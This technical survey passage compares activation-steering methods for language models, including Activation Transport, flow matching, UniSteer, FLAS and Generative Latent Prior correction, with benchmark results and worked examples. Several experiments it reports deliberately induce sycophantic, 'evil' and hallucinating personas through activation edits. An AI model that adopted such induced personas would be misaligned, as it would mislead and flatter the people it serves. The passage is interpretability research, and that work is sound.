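*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to each number in an activation separately. Its method, Activation Transport, sorts the values from examples with and without a concept, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line through the pairs. For two Gaussians, this gives the map in the example. The researchers fit one layer at a time, with the edits to earlier layers already in place, because those edits change what later layers receive. When removing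 a concept, they change only values within the range seen in the examples.

A user can also apply the edit partially:

(1 − λ) · h + λ · h′

Here λ = 1 means full transport, which provides a natural default strength that a steering coefficient lacks. When Rodríguez and colleagues induced concepts such as "football" in Gemma 2 2B, the linear map worked best at about λ = 1, where 87% of sentences contained the concept. A version that matches only the mean needed a λ of about 2.5.

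Matching the spread made little difference elsewhere. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations from Gemma fell from 4.17% to 0.56% with the linear map and 0.54% with the mean-only one. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, the linear map scored 26.0% and the mean-only map 25.1%, up from 21.1% without editing.

Treating each number separately also limits how realistic the result can be. Multiplying each of two numbers by a positive factor and adding a constant leaves the correlation between them unchanged. If the logits for "yellow body" and "yellow crown" are correlated differently in the target states, the edited pair can be unusual even when each number is typical on its own. Rodríguez and colleagues leave joint distributions for future work, and their method does not cover distributions with several peaks.

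An affine map on the whole activation can do more. Representation Surgery, an earlier method described in *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), matches class means and, optionally, covariances. *MidSteer* instead looks for the smallest average change that reverses an activation's linear relationship with the concept. It proves that a reflection achieves this for activations with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. The objective has no term for realism, and reflection kept the state on the circle in the earlier example because the circle is symmetric.

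### Flow matching

Flow matching learns maps that need not be straight lines and can involve all the numbers in an activation at once. Like StyleFlow, it uses a velocity field, which gives each point a direction and speed at each time. But StyleFlow's training has to solve a differential equation for every example, while flow matching turns training into ordinary regression:

1. Draw Gaussian noise a₀ and a natural activation a₁, and pick a random time t between 0 and 1.
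2. Compute the point aₜ = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a₁ on the straight line between them.
3. Train a network to predict the velocity a₁ − a₀ from aₜ and t, with squared error as the loss.

Many lines pass near the same point at the same time, and the network learns the average of their velocities. Following these averages in theory carries the noise distribution as a whole onto the distribution of natural activations, but it doesn't take a particular a₀ to its partner a₁. A smooth velocity field also gives an invertible map, so holes and separate clusters are still difficult to model.

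Flow matching can also start from activations instead of noise. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) transports the distribution of activations from long-winded reasoning to the distribution of activations from concise reasoning. The paper says that a steering vector aligns only the means of the two distributions, while flow matching guarantees exact transport. The guarantee requires a perfectly learned field, which a network trained on a limited sample only approximates.

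### UniSteer

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a single velocity field for many concepts by giving it a description in words, such as "Be concise and harmless". For each of about 270,000 examples from existing datasets, the researchers run a language model over the text and pair its activations at the response tokens with a description. These activations are natural, although many come from text the model didn't write.

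To edit an activation, UniSteer follows the field backwards from t = 1 to an intermediate time τ, conditioned on a description of the source, then forwards to t = 1, conditioned on a description of the target. With τ = 0, this is StyleFlow's procedure. A larger τ undoes less of the original activation before rebuilding it.

The one-number example shows the effect of τ. Start at h = −0.5, with the same two Gaussians as before, and assume that the network has learned both velocity fields exactly:

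| τ | State at time τ | Edited state | Position in the target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.44 | −0.47 | 2.5 standard deviations below the mean |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.3 below |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1 above |

Only the last row reproduces the ideal map. A shallow inversion stays close to the original but may leave the state in a sparse part of the target distribution, even with a perfect model. Shi and colleagues used values of τ from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the task.

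They also amplify the effect of the description. During training they sometimes omit it, so that the network learns a general velocity as well. In the usual form of this technique, classifier-free guidance, the edit then follows

v(no description) + w · [v(description) − v(no description)]

With w = 1, this is the field the network learned for the description. Shi and colleagues searched values of w from 50 to 70 for one benchmark and from 5 to 30 for the others. Such large values exaggerate the concept, and the resulting activations are not guaranteed to stay within the natural distribution.

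Shi and colleagues tested UniSteer on three small instruction-tuned models. One of the tests was AxBench, a benchmark of concepts described in words. Each AxBench task combines an instruction with an unrelated concept that the answer should include. A language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that ignores the concept scores 0 however fluent it is. Shi and colleagues used ten concepts with ten instructions each.

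| AxBench score (maximum 2) | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference steering vector | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Representation engineering | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ODESteer | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| LoReFT | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| UniSteer | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Representation engineering adds the main direction in which contrasting activations differ, ODESteer makes an edit in several steps, and LoReFT learns an edit in a small subspace. The researchers fitted these methods separately to each concept, whereas UniSteer used one network for all of them. This makes UniSteer's two wins more impressive, though 100 answers per model is a small test.

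In all three models, UniSteer was best at inducing traits such as sycophancy. On instructions with up to five constraints, it left the largest model's success rate unchanged at 21.5%. Shi and colleagues suggest that an edit can disturb the model unnecessarily when it already follows its instructions.

None of these tests measures how close the edited activations are to natural ones. The closest to such a measure is a classification experiment, in which UniSteer inverts and rebuilds an activation under each of two labels, "toxic" and "non-toxic", and chooses the label with the smaller reconstruction error. It was right 80% to 85% of the time, so the errors evidently contain some information about the label. But they do not measure likelihood, because they must come from the numerical approximation. Following a velocity field exactly backwards and then forwards under the same label returns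 the original activation, so the error would be zero for both labels.

### FLAS

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, also use a velocity field that depends on a concept description c, but they train it in a very different way. Their method, FLAS, starts from the model's current activation h₀ and moves it in N small steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

T sets the strength of the edit. A small transformer block computes a new velocity v for each token at each step. If v were constant, the result would be an ordinary steering vector with coefficient T.

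The later layers receive the final state, and training rewards them for predicting text that expresses the concept. An extra term pushes the velocities for different concepts apart. No term compares the edited activations with natural ones, so this isn't flow matching in the sense above, despite the similar mathematics.

Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 AxBench concepts, with three steps at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They tested it on concepts absent from training, alongside prompting and HyperSteer, a network that computes a steering vector from a description. The methods in the last two rows must be fitted to each concept, so they can't be tested on unseen ones.

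| AxBench score (maximum 2) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Mean-difference steering vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Activation Transport, layer 20 | 0.144 | 0.270 |

The improvement over prompting is clear on the smaller model but only 0.022 on the larger one, which is less than the uncertainty from choosing 100 test concepts on the smaller model. Jin and colleagues took most of the other scores from earlier papers, and made their own list of unseen concepts because AxBench's isn't public. They ran Activation Transport themselves, and its low score suggests that matching the spread of each number adds little here. These scores aren't comparable with UniSteer's because the models and concepts differ.

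An answer can also score well on AxBench without being sensible. When asked why stars are hard to see in the city, a model steered toward the concept "numerical references" cited 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 of environmental damage, and its answer scored 1.2. The unsteered model gave a sound explanation without such references and scored 0.

With ten steps instead of three, FLAS follows curved paths, whose early steps point in quite different directions from later ones. Jin and colleagues interpret these paths as showing how an edit moves along the surface of natural activations, but the training doesn't support this reading, because the later layers receive only the endpoint and training doesn't reward natural states along the way. The curves do show that a fixed direction is too restrictive for this task. A single-step version scored 0.837 on the smaller model, below the full method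 but above prompting.

### Training on activations or on outputs

StyleFlow, Activation Transport and UniSteer learn from natural internal states, so their training targets realism directly, although strong guidance or mixing old and new vectors can make the results less realistic. FLAS learns only from the output, so its edits may work through hidden pathways that are inactive in natural states.

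FLAS may well be the better tool for someone who just wants Gemma to mention numbers. But a high AxBench score, for either method, is weak evidence of what the model would have written if it had represented the concept on its own. Comparing the edited activations with natural ones from texts that express the concept would test this more directly, but neither Shi and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report such a comparison. Another option is to keep an edit that works and correct its result with a separate prior, which can also be trained with flow matching, as the next section explains.

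## Diffusion models of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, built the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), which can correct an edited activation regardless of the method that produced the edit. GLP is a diffusion model that they trained by flow matching on natural activations, using no edits or concept labels.

### How the prior learns natural activations

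Luo and colleagues ran two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on web text and trained the GLP on one billion activations from a middle layer. Each activation has 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger one. They used the activation at every token except the special one that opens a document, and the GLP models each activation independently of its neighbours.

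The researchers first standardise each activation by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives z₀. The rest of the training is flow matching as in the previous section, except that time runs in the opposite direction from UniSteer's. Here t = 0 is a natural activation and t = 1 is pure noise. For Gaussian noise ε, the mixture at time t and the velocity that the network learns to predict are

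zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε and u = ε − z₀

The velocity points towards the noise, so sampling follows it backwards, from a time t to a slightly earlier time t′:

z at t′ = zₜ + û · (t′ − t)

where û is the network's prediction. Take a single coordinate with z₀ = 2, ε = −1 and t = 0.5. The mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. One step back to t = 0 gives 0.5 + (−3)(−0.5) = 2, the original value. In practice the network predicts only an average velocity, which changes along the way, so the sampler takes many small steps.

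The network is a stack of feedforward blocks like those in Llama, with no attention layers. Each block uses t to scale part of its computation, then adds its output to its input. The stack is twice as wide as the activation because narrower networks generated poor samples in early experiments.

### Correcting an edited activation

The correction adapts SDEdit, a method for making edited images look realistic. Luo and colleagues give it as a short program:

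1. Add the steering vector to the activation: h′ = h + αv.
2. Standardise h′ with the means and standard deviations from training.
3. Add noise at the level t_start = 0.5, which gives half the standardised activation plus half a draw of noise.
4. Denoise from t = 0.5 to t = 0. The program lays out 20 time points, so it takes 19 steps of about 0.026 each.
5. Multiply by the standard deviations, add the means back, and pass the result to the next layer.

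Step 3 needs the noise because the GLP, unlike UniSteer, has no description to switch. Without added noise, running the GLP backwards and then forwards with a perfect sampler would return the edited activation unchanged, however unnatural it was.

A simple case shows what the denoising keeps. Suppose that natural values along the direction of the edit follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and that the edit has pushed the activation out to a. A perfectly trained GLP then returns, on average,

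a · (1 − t) · s / √((1 − t)² · s² + t²)

where t is the noise level. The table gives the share of the push that survives. (Standardising gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 1, but a direction that combines many coordinates can have a larger or smaller one.)

| Natural standard deviation along the edit | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 10% |
| 1 | 97% | 71% |
| 3 | over 99% | 95% |

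The correction mostly removes the parts of an edit that lie in directions where natural activations hardly vary. A narrow autoencoder does something similar, but it either keeps a direction or drops it entirely, whereas the GLP shrinks it by degrees. One pass may not produce a realistic state. In the table, with s = 1 and t = 0.5, an activation 10 standard deviations from the mean still ends up about 7 away.

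### How correction can undo an edit

Return to the circle of radius 1, on which the concept is present in the right half. Steering has moved a state to (1.2, 0.6), which is off the circle at an angle of about 27°. Skip the standardising for now, and suppose that we know only the noisy mixture zₜ and want to infer which natural state it came from. The noise is Gaussian and every natural state has length 1, so the probability of a state at angle θ is proportional to

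exp(κ · cos(θ − θₜ)), with κ = (1 − t) · |zₜ| / t²

where θₜ is the angle of zₜ. When κ is 0, every point on the circle is equally likely, and when κ is large, nearly all the probability lies close to θₜ.

If the drawn noise is zero, θₜ is the edited angle and |zₜ| is 1.34(1 − t), where 1.34 is the edited state's length. κ is then about 1.3 at t = 0.5 and about 21 at t = 0.2. At t = 0.5, a natural state sampled from this distribution falls in the left half of the circle 19% of the time, losing the requested concept. At t = 0.2, samples typically stay within about 12° of the edited angle and almost never cross into the left half.

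The GLP's sampler instead draws noise once and then follows a deterministic path. For the circle, symmetry keeps this path on a straight line from the centre, so the state returns to the circle at the angle of zₜ. With zero noise, it ends at (0.894, 0.447), the same point as with projection, so the second coordinate undergoes the same unrequested change. With random noise, the edit fails if the noise pushes the first coordinate of zₜ below zero.

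| Noise level t | κ with zero noise | Concept lost: random sampling, zero noise | Concept lost: deterministic path, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 43% | 30% |

Standardising would help here, because it stretches the circle relative to the noise. It doubles κ and reduces the 12% to about 4%.

With a perfect prior, a low noise level seems best in the circle example, because the prior returns the state to the circle at any level. A real network learns velocities only for noisy versions of natural activations, so if the edit is large and the noise small, it receives a mixture unlike anything in its training and its prediction may be wrong. The noise should therefore be strong enough to make edited states hard to distinguish from natural ones, but weak enough to preserve whether the concept is present, and for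 some edits no noise level meets both conditions.

The percentages don't carry over to a language model. A standardised activation with 4,096 coordinates has a length of roughly 64, and steering vectors are often about as long as the activation. Even when halved, such a vector moves the mixture by about 32 along the vector's direction, where the noise is only about 0.5. Random noise is therefore very unlikely to flip the edit, although it can on the circle. The prior may instead pull the activation back because natural activations never lie so far out, and how strongly it pulls depends on the concept.

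It therefore makes sense to check validity again after the correction, with a probe not used in the edit. If the concept is gone, the user can lower the noise level, strengthen the edit or draw new noise. Retrying until a probe detects the concept also selects for that probe's errors, so the final check should use a second probe.

### How closely generated activations match natural ones

People can't judge by eye whether a list of 2,048 numbers is a plausible activation, so Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 natural ones. This distance depends on the means and covariances of the two groups. Two samples of natural activations also differ slightly by chance, and this difference is the lowest distance to expect from a generator.

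| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Smallest GLP tested | 0.68 | 5.93 |
| Largest GLP tested | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

Only one GLP was trained for the 8B model. The sparse autoencoder's task was easier, because it reconstructed natural activations while the GLP started from noise. The GLP still did far better on the small model. On the large model, which most of the steering experiments used, it did only slightly better, and both were well above the floor.

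The Fréchet distance also misses any difference beyond mean and covariance. A two-dimensional Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the circle would have a distance of 0 from it, although practically none of its samples would lie on the circle. The researchers also plotted generated and natural activations along the two main directions of variation, and the two sets looked alike after about 20 sampling steps. Like Laguna and colleagues' plots, these can't show differences in other directions. The distances in the table come from runs with 1,000 steps, many more than a correction takes.

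A second check is more directly relevant to correction. Luo and colleagues ran the procedure on unedited activations of the 8B base model, at t = 0.5, and the model's loss when predicting text rose by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for the sparse autoencoder. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 5% and 22%. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, which neither method had trained on, the loss increases were 0.0860 and 0.2224.

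This comparison depends on the noise level, since a GLP that adds no noise returns the activation unchanged and doesn't harm text prediction. The result is more useful as a measure of side effects. At t = 0.5, correcting an activation that needs no correction replaces enough of it to harm text prediction, but only slightly on average.

### Scaling the prior

Luo and colleagues trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on the small Llama model. The training loss followed

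L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The 0.52 is the estimated floor. Some loss is unavoidable because a mixture doesn't determine which activation and noise produced it. For comparison, a network that always predicted a velocity of zero would score about 2.

The researchers state that 60 times more compute halves the gap to the floor. This matches the formula, since 60^0.169 ≈ 2.0. The largest GLP used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76, or 0.24 above the floor. Their longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics processor, so halving the gap again would take about 340 days on the same hardware if the trend continued.

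Better-trained priors also corrected steering better. The researchers steered the small Llama model towards positive sentiment, using vectors at least as long as the average activation, and scored the text for sentiment and fluency. The average score rose as the prior's training loss fell. They generated only 20 tokens for each of 100 prompts per setting with each GLP checkpoint, but the trend held across many checkpoints. This suggests that training loss can help researchers choose between priors without running a new steering experiment each time.

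### Steering with and without correction

Strong steering usually makes text express a concept more but read less well. Comparing methods at a single steering coefficient is unfair, because correction may improve fluency just by weakening the edit. Luo and colleagues therefore tried a range of coefficients for each method and plotted concept scores against fluency scores. The best combinations of the two scores form a frontier, and a better method reaches a higher concept score at the same fluency.

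The first of three experiments on the 8B model steered the base version with 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, using five instructions for each. A language model scored the outputs from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the feature's published description. Correction improved the trade-off frontier between the two scores. This suggests that some feature edits had failed because they took the activation out of distribution, not only because the description was wrong.

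Neither score measures whether the output follows the instruction, as one of the published examples shows. The instruction was to solve a cubic equation, and the feature stood for proper nouns and significant dates. Steering alone produced a list of letters and numbers. With correction, the model wrote about a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983, which fits the feature well but doesn't solve the cubic. Fluency was low both without correction (0.56) and with it (0.65).

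The second experiment steered the instruction-tuned version toward evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, although the GLP had been trained on the base version. For each trait, the model answered 20 questions ten times, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Correction improved the frontier for all three traits. For the evil persona, an uncorrected coefficient of 2 and a corrected one of 3 gave the same fluency score of 34, a level at which text is barely coherent. When Shi and colleagues tested UniSteer on similar traits, they counted only answers with a coherence score above 40.

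The third tested sentiment again, using 1,000 prompts and no language-model judge. A classifier scored sentiment on a five-point scale, and fluency was measured by the average negative log-probability the model itself gave the text. Correction improved the frontier for both positive and negative sentiment.

This result matters because a judge may give high scores to the kind of prose a generator tends to write. The replacement measure also has a weakness, because it probably overrates repetitive text, which a language model can easily predict. At equal measured fluency, steering alone continued one prompt by repeating the same sentence about being a good student, while the corrected model wrote a varied and sensible continuation. The measure may therefore understate the benefit of correction here.

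All three experiments scored text, not activations. Better text at the same concept strength is indirect evidence that correction made the edited states more natural. The benefit was largest when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, so correction offers less to users who need only weaker steering.

### An independent test on proteins

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) applied the method to ESM-2, a model that fills in missing amino acids in a protein sequence. They steered three properties (hydrophobicity, electric charge and instability) and measured both the activations and the outputs. In each of 30 rounds, they hid 10% of the sequence, steered the activations at the hidden positions, corrected them using a noise level of t = 0.7, and let the model fill in the hidden amino acids.

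Correction made this steering much stronger. At a medium strength, the difference between the effects of steering hydrophobicity up and down was 0.08 without correction, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 1.58 with it. Heavy noise often erases the edit on the circle, but here the noise may have helped by also erasing evidence of the original property, which would otherwise pull the output back.

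In a control run with no steering, correction alone raised hydrophobicity by 1.15 in proteins that started low and by 0.54 in proteins that started high. Without correction, the same loop raised the low group by 0.35 and lowered the high group by 0.28. The prior thus added hydrophobicity in both groups, by about 1.8 times the property's natural standard deviation. A researcher who steered only upwards would have mistakenly attributed this shift to the steering vector.

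Hinjos and Urcelay also clamped features of a sparse autoencoder to produce structural patterns, with noise at t = 0.5. Correction favoured some requests over others. With the clamp at zero, correction raised the share of the protein folded into helices from 54% to 77%. When they asked for strands at the strongest setting, the share of strands was 11% without correction and 6% with it. In the strand test, the prior worked against the requested concept, although strands were rare in both conditions.

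They used the GLP's loss on an activation to measure how unusual it was. The loss averaged 0.869 for natural activations, rose to 1.743 under the strongest steering for hydrophobicity, and fell to 0.944 after one correction, which removed about 91% of the increase. But the GLP was used both to make the correction and to evaluate it, so the loss may not detect the GLP's own errors. A separately trained prior would provide a better test.

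The improvement also didn't last. When ESM-2 processed the finished sequences, the corrected ones produced activations no more typical than the uncorrected ones. The predicted quality of the protein's fold fell sharply in both groups. It fell just as much without steering or correction, so Hinjos and Urcelay blame the repeated rewriting of the sequence.

This failure matters less when correcting a concept in an image classifier, because the later layers run once and no output is fed back as input. But the drift towards typical values could affect a classifier just as much. Users can measure this drift by applying the correction to unedited activations and checking how each concept's probe output changes.

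Their scaling result was weaker than the original. The fitted exponent was 0.056, compared with 0.169 for Llama, so ten times the compute reduces the gap to the floor by about 12% instead of 32%. The runs covered only about a tenfold range of compute, and the researchers treat the fit as describing these runs rather than as a general law.

### A prior that has no concept to aim for

The GLP learns which activations are typical overall, not which are typical for a given concept. Suppose a user tells a bird classifier that a bird has black wings, but the rest of the activation still indicates a cardinal. An unconditional prior may restore the red wings because they fit a cardinal better. It is most likely to undo edits that specify rare combinations, and these are often the cases where the model needs correction.

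Luo and colleagues suggest conditioning the prior on the original, clean activation. This would preserve details that the noise erases, but it wouldn't give the prior information about what the user asked for. UniSteer provides that information by conditioning its flow on text.

Hinjos and Urcelay propose another remedy, which is to guide the denoising towards the concept with a gradient. If p(c | zₜ) is a probe's probability for the requested value c, the guided velocity is

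û − (t / (1 − t)) · ∇ log p(c | zₜ)

Because sampling runs backwards in time, subtracting the gradient moves the activation towards the concept. The probe has to work on noisy activations, so it must be trained separately. Hinjos and Urcelay leave this for future work.

### Separate tokens and the cost of correction

The GLP corrects each token independently, with separate noise. It therefore can't detect when two corrected tokens are individually typical but inconsistent with each other, for example when one reflects a cheerful sentence and the next a gloomy one. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest modelling several tokens together.

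An experiment with FLAS, the concept-conditioned method from the previous section, gives some idea of how much context from other tokens helps. When Jin and colleagues removed the layer that shares information between tokens, the score on unseen concepts fell modestly, from 1.015 to 0.969. Context might matter more or less to a prior, because FLAS learns from the output and not from natural activations. UniSteer also processes tokens together and receives each token's position. Shi and colleagues found that when an answer had to open with a given phrase, UniSteer's edits aligned best with that requirement at the start of the answer.

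Each GLP also covers a single layer, though Luo and colleagues tried one for all 16 layers of the small Llama model, giving it the layer's position as an extra input. Its Fréchet distance at the middle layer was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a GLP specialised for that layer. The higher distance may be acceptable to someone who edits several layers and would otherwise have to train a prior for each.

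Correcting an activation with the GLP for the 8B model takes about eight times as much arithmetic per token as the language model does, because the GLP has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 19 times per token. For the small Llama model, the largest GLP is about three times the size of the model it corrects. FLAS, by comparison, has 255 million trainable parameters for a 9-billion-parameter model and runs them three times per token, which adds less than a tenth to the arithmetic. The extra computation for a GLP would hardly matter when correcting one X-ray's activation, but it could rule out correction for a chatbot that steers every token.
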